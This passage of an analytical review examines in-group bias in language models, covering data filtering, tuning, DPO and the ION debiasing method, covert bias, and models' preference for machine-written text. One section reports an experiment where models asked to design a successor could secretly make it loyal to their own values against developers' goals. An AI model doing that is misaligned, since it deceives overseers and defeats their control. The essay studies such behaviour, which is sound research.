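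According to an early version of the paper by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2's "We are" sentences moved toward neutral when it was trained on Republican tweets with the warm sentences removed. The paper mentions no matching change in the "They are" sentences. This suggests that the filter mostly changed how the model wrote about "us", as expected from the arithmetic. But a move from positive to neutral would not by itself lower the hostility ratio, which counts positive and neutral sentences together. Either more "We are" sentences became negative or fewer "They are" sentences did. Determining which happened requires the share of "They are" sentences that were negative after each kind of filtering, which can't be worked out from an odds ratio alone.

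Hu and colleagues suggest that, if language models can stand in for social media users, showing people fewer posts that are hostile to an out-group or warm toward their own group might reduce polarization. This is plausible for hostile posts. For warm posts, the lower hostility score may only mean that "we" sentences became less warm, and a platform that hid these posts would leave its users with just as many insults to read.

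### From a small model to pretraining

Hu and colleagues present the extra training as an approximation of the effect of pretraining data. This is reasonable in one respect, because both stages use next-token prediction. A model that picks up bias from tweets during the extra training could also pick it up from web pages during pretraining.

But Study 2 trained GPT-2 on the tweets last, after pretraining had finished. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing by adding invented documents about AI behavior to the training of larger models. Adding them only near the end changed the models' behavior more than adding them throughout, even with about a tenth as much text, at least before any tuning. If tweets work the same way, Study 2 overstates how much the same tweets would matter if they were scattered through billions of web pages.

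The filtering experiment also started from a model that already had the bias. At best, it shows that filtering can prevent partisan tweets from adding more bias and can reduce solidarity in a small model. The experiment did not filter the original web text, where GPT-2 presumably learned its bias. Hu and colleagues predicted in an early version of their paper that cleaning the pretraining text would probably reduce the bias further, which is plausible but untested.

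Other evidence suggests that pretraining is the likely source of the bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instructions and answers that developers had used to tune each one. They tuned each model on each set, repeating each of the four combinations with three random seeds (different random starting conditions). They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, including in-group bias.

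The models grouped more clearly by their pretraining than by their tuning data. If the tuning data had caused the bias, models tuned on the same data should have resembled each other most. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned, and conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

This evidence helps identify the stage at which biases arise, but it is of little help in identifying the text responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text, and any of these differences could explain why versions tuned from the same pretrained model have similar biases. The conclusion also concerns the overall pattern across 32 biases, and in-group bias could be an exception. Establishing that particular text causes a bias requires pretraining the same kind of model on different text.

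### Removing toxic text before training

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made such experiments practical by using very small training sets. Their models learn from about 100 million words of text, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. That is roughly the number of words a 13-year-old has heard. Training one model takes about 30 hours of graphics chip time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the older model that theirs imitate.

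The researchers measured stereotypes with pairs of sentences, counting how often a model found the stereotyped version more likely than the other. They found that 3.39% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful and tried three changes:

| Change to the training text | Effect on stereotypes | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Have a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences | Small fall | Slight gain |
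| Delete the toxic sentences | Clear fall | Slight loss |
| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones | Slight loss |

The last row is the kind of check that Hu and colleagues' filtering experiment lacked. Better language models tend to show more stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between language ability and stereotyping across nine small models of this kind. A filter could therefore seem to reduce bias just by making a model worse at language. Here, both deletions reduced language ability by the same amount, but only deleting toxic sentences greatly reduced stereotyping, so the content of those sentences must have contributed to the bias.

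Rewriting the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the larger model that rewrote them may have introduced its own style and biases. If so, developers who clean their data with a language model risk replacing the biases they remove with the model's own.

Adding text also worked. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender swapped, so a sentence about a male doctor was paired with one about a female doctor. This made the training text 59% longer and kept stereotypes from growing as they did in the ordinary run. Adding the same number of random duplicates had only a small effect. The researchers repeated the gender-swapping experiment with four random seeds and got similar results each time.

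These experiments are good evidence that pretraining text causes stereotypes, but a stereotype about women is different from a preference for one's own group. The models also learn by filling in missing words rather than by continuing a text, so they can't take the "We are" test in its usual form. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models.

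### Text about AI

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is closer to the third view, that models might treat AI systems as their own group. They tested whether a model behaves worse because people write so much about dangerous AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI.

One model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from the same text with documents about AI and about menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000 removed, which made up about 9% of the main training text. Two more models learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and AI systems behaving well for the other. These documents added about 1% to the text and included news articles, research papers and stories.

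The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents and so tested whether the effect carried over. These are the shares of answers in which each model chose the bad action:

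| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and this effect carried over almost fully to the other questions. Tice and colleagues conclude that models learn from their training text how an AI is expected to behave and then behave that way.

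The evidence that negative text causes harm is weaker. Random choice would select the bad action 50% of the time, so the documents about misbehaving AI only moved the model from slightly below chance to chance. They had no effect on questions without matching documents. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices, but it removed neutral and favorable discussion along with the warnings, so the warnings may not explain the whole difference.

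The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per version, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could easily explain a rise from 45% to 51%.

Some of the effect lasted after tuning. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the tuned model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the one with added good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model that had seen extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better after tuning than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

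None of this measures group favoritism, because a model that secretly makes its successor loyal to itself is serving its own values, which need not include concern for other AI systems. Still, the experiment supports one step in the argument for the third view, because it shows that what people write about AI can affect how a model acts when it is told that it is an AI. It also suggests that the direction of the effect may depend on the text. A direct test would vary how the training text describes relations between humans and AI, then have the model divide something between humans and AI systems. No published pretraining experiment seems to have done this, or to have measured the gap between "we" and "they".

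### What else a filter removes

Hu and colleagues worry that filtering could remove authentic viewpoints along with the bias. Their own filter carries this risk because it deletes every positive sentence with "we" and every negative sentence with "they". It would remove a political party's boast about itself, but also a minority's expression of pride in its history. A complaint such as "They denied us the vote" would probably be removed too, even if true. People with good reason to complain about another group would therefore lose more of their text than people with no complaints.

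Filters already in use have had similar effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a study of filters meant to reduce harm, cites research linking the filtering of C4, the web collection that Hu and colleagues used in Study 1, to a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. It also cites evidence that language filters can exclude the writing of some categories of people altogether.

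C4's filtering didn't remove social identity bias either. C4 had the highest hostility score of the four collections of human text that Hu and colleagues tested. The collections differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that filtering raised the score. But text without obvious abuse can still describe "us" much more favorably than "them", and a filter for toxic language isn't designed to detect that difference.

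A model may also need to see hostility to recognize it. In an experiment reported in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers mixed posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into the clean text of C4. The more toxic text they added, the more toxic the base models became, but the models also developed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers then steered the models away from toxicity, those that had seen more toxic text became less toxic than the others. A chatbot that moderates a forum or advises someone in a dispute needs to be able to recognize hostility, and heavy filtering could remove that ability.

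The worry that filtering removes viewpoints is therefore serious for filters as broad as the one in Study 2, particularly if developers apply them to all pretraining text. It is less serious when only toxic sentences are deleted, though someone still has to decide what counts as toxic. Adding text avoids much of the problem because it keeps every existing viewpoint. Adding gender-swapped sentences reduced stereotypes in the small models, and adding documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than removing text about AI. For group bias, the equivalent would be adding friendly sentences about "them".

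## Whether tuning removes the bias or hides it

Instruction and preference tuning, unlike filtering of the training text, start after the model has learned to write more warmly about "us" than about "them". If that gap shrinks after tuning, the association behind it may have weakened, or the model may only have stopped expressing it in the kinds of exchange that tuning covers. In the second case, the bias could reappear in other kinds of exchange.

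### Base models against tuned ones

Hu and colleagues compared open base models with tuned counterparts:

| Kind of tuning | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | OPT | OPT-IML |
| Instruction | BLOOM | BLOOMZ |
| Instruction | Pythia | Dolly 2.0 |
| Preference | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 DPO |
| Preference | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
| Preference | Mistral-7B | Starling-7B |
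| Preference | Mixtral-8x7B | OpenChat3.5-7B |

The instruction-tuned models showed significantly less hostility than the base models, but not significantly less solidarity. The hostility result may depend heavily on one family, because four of the nine instruction-tuned models that Hu and colleagues tested in these families are versions of BLOOMZ, and none of those four showed significant hostility.

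The preference-tuned models tended to score lower on both measures, and Hu and colleagues suggest that human feedback could help reduce biases that models learn from their training text. One pair is poorly matched, since Mixtral-8x7B is several times larger than OpenChat3.5-7B. A bigger problem is that the base models continued the bare "We are" or "They are", while the preference-tuned models got the longer prompt with a random web sentence.

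Hu and colleagues are right that the random sentences introduce no bias overall, because they favor neither pronoun, but these sentences can still shrink the gap between the pronouns. Suppose that 48% of a model's "We are" sentences and 32% of its "They are" sentences are positive, which gives an odds ratio of 1.96. If adding a context sentence to the prompt makes half of the model's sentences take their tone from the context, and 40% of those are positive whichever pronoun they start with, the overall shares become 44% and 36%. The odds ratio then falls to 1.40 without any tuning.

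A few tuned models could respond to both prompts, and Hu and colleagues report how their scores changed with the longer one:

| Model | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | Lower | Lower |
| Dolly 2.0 | Lower | No considerable fall |
| Gemma-7B-IT | No fall reported | Lower |
| text-bison | Higher | Higher |

The prompt alone can therefore move the scores in either direction, and in most of these cases it lowered at least one. The prompt probably accounts for some of the apparent effect of preference tuning, but we can't tell how much from these four results.

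Hu and colleagues compared Tulu 2 DPO with Llama 2, which differs from it in instruction tuning, preference tuning and the prompt used. Comparing Tulu 2 DPO with Tulu 2, which was also among the 77 models, would have been fairer. Both have instruction tuning, so both can answer the longer prompt, and they differ only in the preference tuning added to Tulu 2 DPO.

They also found that preference-tuned models still showed significant in-group bias, and suggested a link to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. That link seems unlikely for the sentence test, because a random web sentence contains no user opinion for the model to agree with.

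### Ten Chinese-language models

Liu and colleagues, whose analysis of Chinese-language conversations came up earlier, also ran the sentence test in Mandarin. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and five instruction-tuned ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Qwen.

Written Mandarin suits this test better than English because it has three common forms of "they", all pronounced *tāmen*: 他们 for people in general, 她们 for groups of women, and 它们 for things and animals. The researchers used only the first two, so uses of "they" for things and animals can't affect the scores. They could also compare a group of women with a group of unspecified gender without changing anything else in the prompt.

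They used eight openings, such as "We usually", "Our way is" and "We believe", and the same openings with each form of "they". They also wrote prompts for 240 social groups that matter in China, including Tibetans, Shanghainese, doctoral graduates and people with hepatitis B. These prompts begin "As X, we are" or "As X, they are", so both versions describe the same group. They collected 297,600 responses in total.

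Three programs labeled the tone of each sentence, and the researchers used the majority label. It matched their own labels for 83.5% of a sample of 200 sentences. They also scored toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that rates from 0 to 1 how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Tone and toxicity don't always match, since criticism of a policy is negative but harmless, while a flattering stereotype about women is positive and may still do harm.

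Nearly all the models showed both solidarity and hostility in the tone of their sentences. Many odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2, well below the averages of 1.93 and 2.15 that Hu and colleagues found in English with different prompts and scoring. The base models showed much more hostility than solidarity. In most of the tuned models, the two were closer to equal, and the gaps in tone were often smaller.

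Toxicity was higher in "They" sentences for nearly all models, usually by 0.01 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning often narrows the gap in tone, but that the gap in toxicity is more persistent. We would expect this if tuning taught models to sound pleasant about outsiders without changing much else.

But we can't tell which gap shrank more, because the gap in tone is measured as an odds ratio and the gap in toxicity as a difference in points. The toxicity gap was also small to begin with, and part of it did shrink. Base models wrote more toxic sentences with the form of "they" for groups of women than with the form for groups in general, and this difference was smaller in the tuned models.

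In one example that Liu and colleagues print, a model wrote that "they", meaning women, "are often labeled as 'bad women'". This sentence describes a prejudice and could come from someone who objects to it, but a program that looks for negative tone or rude words may well count it against the model.

The comparison of base and tuned models has the same flaw as Hu and colleagues' study, because the tuned models' prompts included a sentence from the web. Only one pair, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B, is the same model before and after tuning, and that pair is of little use. The researchers' filter for short and repetitive sentences left only 15% to 23% of the tuned model's output, compared with 60% to 68% of the base model's. The tuned Qwen3-8B also had less balanced solidarity and hostility than the other tuned models.

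The results for tone toward the 240 groups come from Qwen3-8B-Base alone. Its odds ratios were typically above 1.4 for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but near or below 1 for ethnic groups within China and for groups defined by level of education. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may protect some groups more than others, but a base model has not been through safety training, so differences in the pretraining text are a likelier cause of this pattern.

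The study's real conversations were with ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about tuning in Chinese models. The finding of almost no gap among users is based on only 493 sentences.

### How direct preference optimization works

Neither study controlled the preference tuning, so neither can show what it changes. Prama and colleagues did control it, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier methods trained a reward model to predict which answers raters would like, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model.

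Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For the pronoun test, the prompt could be "They are", the preferred answer "our neighbors from across the river" and the rejected answer "the people who ruined this town". Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

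Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives to the same answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior.

The formula comes from two assumptions. The first is that raters choose one answer over another with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how good the two answers are. The second is that the ideal model maximizes the average $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. For such a model, $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share that term, so it cancels in $r_w - r_l$, which leaves the expression in the formula.

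At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the friendly answer and cuts the probability of the hostile one to a quarter, the bracket becomes $\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{4} = \log 8$, or about 2.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the loss falls to about 0.59, and more training would push the two probabilities further apart.

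This loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so it falls by the same amount whether tuning has removed the model's association between "they" and insults or has only taught it to avoid insults after prompts like these. Because the loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities compare, tuning can also lower it by making the hostile answer rarer without making the friendly one more likely.

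### Personas and the ION method

Political personas can bring out hostility that a tuned chatbot doesn't show by default. In their 2025 study, Prama and colleagues told models to consider themselves a conservative or a liberal in US politics and then collected "We are" and "They are" sentences as before. GPT-4.1 rated the hostility of the "They are" sentences from 0 to 100:

| Model | No persona | Liberal | Conservative |
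|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest score without a persona, and the conservative persona nearly doubled it. Telling the models to write about the opposing party raised hostility by a further 9.1% on average for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones. Liberal personas generally showed at least as much solidarity as conservative ones.

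These persona scores show that the models can still write hostile text about a group after tuning. But they are weak evidence of a hidden bias, because a model may be able to portray a bigot convincingly without being biased itself, as a novelist can.

Prama and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with a method they call ION (Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization). They had language models write "We are" and "They are" sentences without a persona and with each of the two personas, and kept the sentences that GPT-4.1 rated as most biased. GPT-4.1 then gave a moral judgment of each sentence, with reasons, and rewrote that judgment to be neutral and consider several perspectives. The final set had 3,000 sentences, split equally between "us" and "them" and across the persona settings.

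The researchers trained Llama 2, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 in two steps, first on the neutral judgments and then with DPO, using the neutral judgment as the preferred answer and the biased one as the rejected answer. For the prompt "They are the people who ruined this town", the rejected answer might be agreement that such people deserve contempt, while the preferred one might be a question about what happened to the town and who else had a part in it.

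For comparison, the researchers tested the original models, the same models with one to three examples in the prompt, and models with only one of the two training steps. These are the scores without a persona, again on the scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama 2: solidarity | Llama 2: hostility | GPT-2: solidarity | GPT-2: hostility | Gemma-2: solidarity | Gemma-2: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
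| Original model | 64.1 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 56.7 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 49.9 | 59.9 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 47.7 |
| First step only | 37.2 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| DPO only | 29.5 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| ION (both steps) | 22.6 | 18.4 | 21.4 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 27.3 |

Examples in the prompt helped little, and either training step alone achieved most of the reduction. Prama and colleagues summarize the result as a cut in "sentiment divergence" of up to 69%. That figure matches the fall in solidarity for GPT-2 and Gemma-2, although hostility in Llama 2 fell further, by 76%. Both percentages are reductions in average ratings, not in the difference between "we" and "they".

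The researchers also report that the gap on the happiness dictionary fell by nearly 90%, from 0.47 to 0.05. But they also give 0.47 as the figure for sentences written by GPT-4.1, Grok-3.0 and the other models in the first part of the study, and they retrained only one of those models, Gemma-2. If both 0.47 figures are the same measurement, the "before" and "after" sentences come largely from different models.

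The drop in the table's ratings is too large to be sampling error, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the neutral judgments and rated the results, so ION may have partly taught the models to write in a style that GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same amount of calm text about something else, such as gardening. Without it, we can't tell how much of the drop came from what the text said about groups and how much from a shift toward a calmer tone.

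ION carried over to a slightly different task, since the models were trained to judge sentences and tested on writing them. Otherwise, the results cover the same two pronouns and three persona settings as the training data. Prama and colleagues report no results for groups left out of the training, or for other tasks such as dividing points or choosing whose answer to trust. They leave ION's effect on the topics and style of a model's writing to future work.

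Personas still affected hostility after ION. In Llama 2, the hostility score was 18.4 without a persona, 35.5 with the conservative persona and 35.1 with the liberal one. The original model scored 95.6 and 95.2 with the same personas, so the training clearly reduced hostility with personas as well. But the conservative persona still added 17 points, compared with 20 in the original model, where scores were already near the top of the scale. In Gemma-2, the conservative persona's effect fell from 29 points to less than 3.

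### Inside the retrained models

Prama and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside models after ION. They ranked connections as they had when comparing solidarity and hostility, then counted how many of the original model's top 300 were still in the top 300 after training. They used a second set of models, trained on the complete works of Shakespeare, to measure how much the ranking changes after training unrelated to the bias.

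In GPT-2 Small, 98% of the top 300 connections stayed the same after ION, whether they were ranked for solidarity, hostility or both combined. Prama and colleagues conclude that debiasing can change a small model's behavior while leaving these connections largely in place. The overlap is consistent with ION having hidden the bias but doesn't prove that it did, because the ranking compares the connections' importance and doesn't measure how strong a signal they carry. If ION had halved the signal on every connection, the top 300 would be the same but the bias would be much weaker.

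The larger models changed more. In Llama-3 8B, none of the top connections for solidarity survived ION, although 84% of those in the combined ranking did. This doesn't show that ION removed the bias either, because training on Shakespeare also changed the larger models a great deal. It left only 2% of the top solidarity connections in Llama-2 7B and 10% of the top hostility connections in GPT-2 Large. Almost any further training can therefore change the ranking.

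### Covert bias in tuned models

Research on race shows more clearly that tuning can change a model's open statements more than its other behavior. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models short texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. They had the models describe the writers, match them with jobs and judge them in imaginary criminal cases.

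The models, all from 2024 or earlier and including GPT-4, linked the African American English texts with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. They also chose conviction and the death penalty more often for the writers of those texts. When a prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer models described them far more favorably. Training on human feedback weakened these overt stereotypes but not the ones that dialect triggered, so the gap between the two widened. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models to superficially conceal racism.

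Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split in eight tuned models. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked directly still followed many of them in two indirect tests. The first was adapted from the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people pair groups with good or bad words, and had the models assign words to one of two groups. The second had them make a decision about two people. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend people with Caucasian names as supervisors and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work.

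One objection to the word test is that it forces a choice. A model that has to assign "pleasant" and "unpleasant" to two groups may have only a stereotype to go on, and a person who knew the stereotype but rejected it might give the same answers. The objection is weaker against the second test, because a biased recommendation can harm someone whether or not the model would endorse the stereotype.

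The later paper *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the word "conceal". It compared tuned models with their untuned versions and found that tuning increased bias in word-association tests. On ambiguous prompts, where "black" could mean a color or a race, the tuned models represented race less strongly in their internal activity than the untuned ones, and strengthening that representation reduced the bias. This suggests that a tuned model is careful about race only when it represents the prompt as being about race. When it doesn't, the model isn't concealing a judgment, because its caution was never triggered, though the result for the person affected is the same.

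These three studies concern stereotypes about particular groups, not a preference for one's own group. They make it plausible that the "We are" test misses some favoritism in tuned models, since asking for a sentence about "them" is about as overt as asking about race. The experiments with arbitrary groups also suggest this, since fully tuned models such as GPT-5.6 Terra strongly favored their own side, and GPT-6 Astra did so after seeing a log of groups favoring themselves. But no one seems to have run both the "We are" test and the points test on the same model before and after tuning, so there is no direct evidence that tuning reduced one kind of favoritism and left the other in place.

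### A test that could separate removal from concealment

Such an experiment would start with one base model and save a copy after each stage of tuning. Every copy would get the same prompts, including the context sentence, with the same group called "we" in some and "they" in others. The experiment would also measure favoritism in ways the tuning had not covered, such as the ratings of other people's emotions used by Hou and colleagues, or the division of points. If tuning narrowed the gap only in the sentences, it would have changed how the model writes about groups but not how it treats them.

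A tuned model could show only a small gap on every test and still have the original bias, so the most informative test would be to train it a little further on text unrelated to groups, such as recipes. If the gap returned to nearly its original size, the tuning must have hidden the bias without removing it, because recipes couldn't have taught it again. If the gap stayed small, removal would be the better explanation. The base model would also need to be trained on the same recipes, to show how much they affect the gap by themselves.

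One test would be to train the tuned model on partisan tweets and count how many it takes to bring the hostility back. If the model relearned it much faster than a model that had never had the bias, the tuning probably left some of the bias in place.

Prama and colleagues have already trained separate models on ION and on Shakespeare. For the first version, they would only need to train the ION models on Shakespeare and repeat the "We are" test.

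## Whether the preference for machine-written text is loyalty or taste

Loyalty can explain the choices in Laurito and colleagues' experiment only if the models detected from the unlabeled prose that an AI wrote it, and favored it for that reason. Taste is a simpler explanation, because a model may prefer a certain kind of prose whoever wrote it. The two are hard to tell apart because the prose most familiar to a model is usually its own.

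### Perplexity

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, which is low when the text is easy for the model to predict. It uses the same token probabilities that training adjusts:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. A text that the model predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, because the model generated it by picking tokens to which it gave high probability.

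Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether perplexity explains self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers when judging. They had eight models judge pairs of model-written answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models, three of which slightly underrated their own answers.

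Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexity for six of the models, all small open ones. Four favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Among answers of similar perplexity, it made little difference to those four whether they had written the answer themselves. The researchers conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

This is good evidence for taste in those four models, which developers have long since replaced. But the analysis leaves out GPT-4, which showed the most self-preference. One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the theory poorly. It favored low-perplexity text and had lower perplexity on its own answers, yet it was one of the models that underrated their own answers.

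A later study found some self-preference that perplexity doesn't seem to explain. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check answers against a list of criteria. They divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following simple instructions. If familiarity were the only cause, all three should be about 1. However, the matching is coarse, and a judge's own answers may still have been the most familiar in that quarter.

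### Search models that learn the preference

A preference for machine-written text can also arise in systems that don't generate text. A dense retriever is a search model that converts a question and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Earlier studies found that these models rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) pointed out that those studies covered only fully trained models, and they measured the preference at different stages of training.

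They used two collections of human-written passages, one for checking scientific claims and one for answering general questions. Llama 2 had rewritten every passage while keeping its meaning, and both versions competed in the same ranking. The table shows how often one search model, Contriever, put the human or the machine-written version of a correct passage in first place:

| Contriever's training | Scientific claims: human | Scientific claims: machine | General questions: human | General questions: machine |
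|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only, without labeled examples | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Further training on MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Further training on the collection's human passages | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Further training on Llama 2's versions | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Before further training on MS MARCO, the standard dataset for search models, Contriever preferred human text and the other search models had mixed preferences. The training reversed Contriever's preference. Across four search models and two collections, training on MS MARCO led to a preference for machine-written text in seven of eight cases, and so did training on Llama 2's versions.

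Training a model on machine-written passages unsurprisingly leads it to favor them, but training on MS MARCO, which consists of human writing, has the same effect, and Xion and Nejdl leave open why. Perplexity doesn't seem to be the reason, because the search models scored the more predictable version of a passage higher only about half the time, as expected by chance, and Contriever did so in just 42% of the pairs of scientific passages. The perplexities may be unreliable, though, because they came from a word-predicting component that the researchers attached to each search model afterwards.

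A search model has no writing of its own to be loyal to and never describes itself as an AI, so its preference for machine-written text must be a taste acquired in training. Chatbots work differently, and their preference could still have other causes, but the pattern can arise without loyalty.

### The own-model premium

Loyalty to oneself should show up as an extra preference for one's own text. Laurito and colleagues' five models each wrote descriptions and each chose among them, so their results can reveal one. Żatuchin looked for it by splitting each result into parts:

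$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which model $j$ chose model $i$'s text over the human one, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The generator effect $a_i$ is how strongly all models prefer model $i$'s text, and the selector effect $b_j$ is how strongly model $j$ prefers machine-written text in general. The own-model premium $\gamma$ applies only when $i = j$, and $e_{ij}$ is noise.

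An invented example with three models shows why the first two effects matter:

| Writer | Chosen by A | Chosen by B | Chosen by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 45% | 40% |

Model A chooses its own text 80% of the time, which can be explained without self-preference. B and C also choose A's text most often, and A chooses machine-written text more often than they do, whichever model wrote it. In a complete table like this one, the premium is the average of the diagonal cells, where models judge their own text, minus the average of the rest. Both averages are 60%, so the premium is zero. If every model chose its own text 6 points more often, the diagonal would be 86%, 66% and 46%, and the premium would be 6 points.

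Chance can also produce a premium. Żatuchin checked how likely this was with a permutation test, which shuffles the names of the choosing models and recalculates the premium for each arrangement. In the example with the 6-point premium, the three models can be arranged in six ways. The true arrangement gives 6 points, three others give 0, and two give −3. The true arrangement has the highest premium, but this would happen by chance one time in six, so three models are too few to rule out chance. With five models there are 120 arrangements, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

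These are Żatuchin's results for the real data:

| Items | Own-model premium (points) | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 | 0.24 |
| Papers | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 | 0.74 |
| Films | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 | 0.07 |
| All three | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is 1.9 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 4. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could easily miss one below about 3 points. In 4 of 15 cases, the model with the strongest preference for a text was the one that wrote it, compared with 3 expected by chance.

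Counting each of the 21,828 choices as separate evidence would make the pooled premium look highly significant, the opposite of Żatuchin's conclusion. But the results for each pair of models vary about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent, mostly because of the films. For instance, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs of the same test. Żatuchin is right to treat each pair of models as the unit of evidence, though the variation caused by the films could still hide a premium.

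A premium of zero does not rule out loyalty to AI systems as a group. A model that favored all AI authors equally would choose machine-written text more often, whichever AI wrote it, and the formula would count this in $\mu$ and $b_j$. But such a model should have little reason to prefer one AI author to another, and the five models chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions far less often than GPT-4's. A shared taste explains that difference directly. Group loyalty could explain it only if GPT-4's prose were easier to recognize as an AI's.

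Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in the question. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and its business depends partly on whether different engines prefer the same text. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

### A larger premium in another dataset

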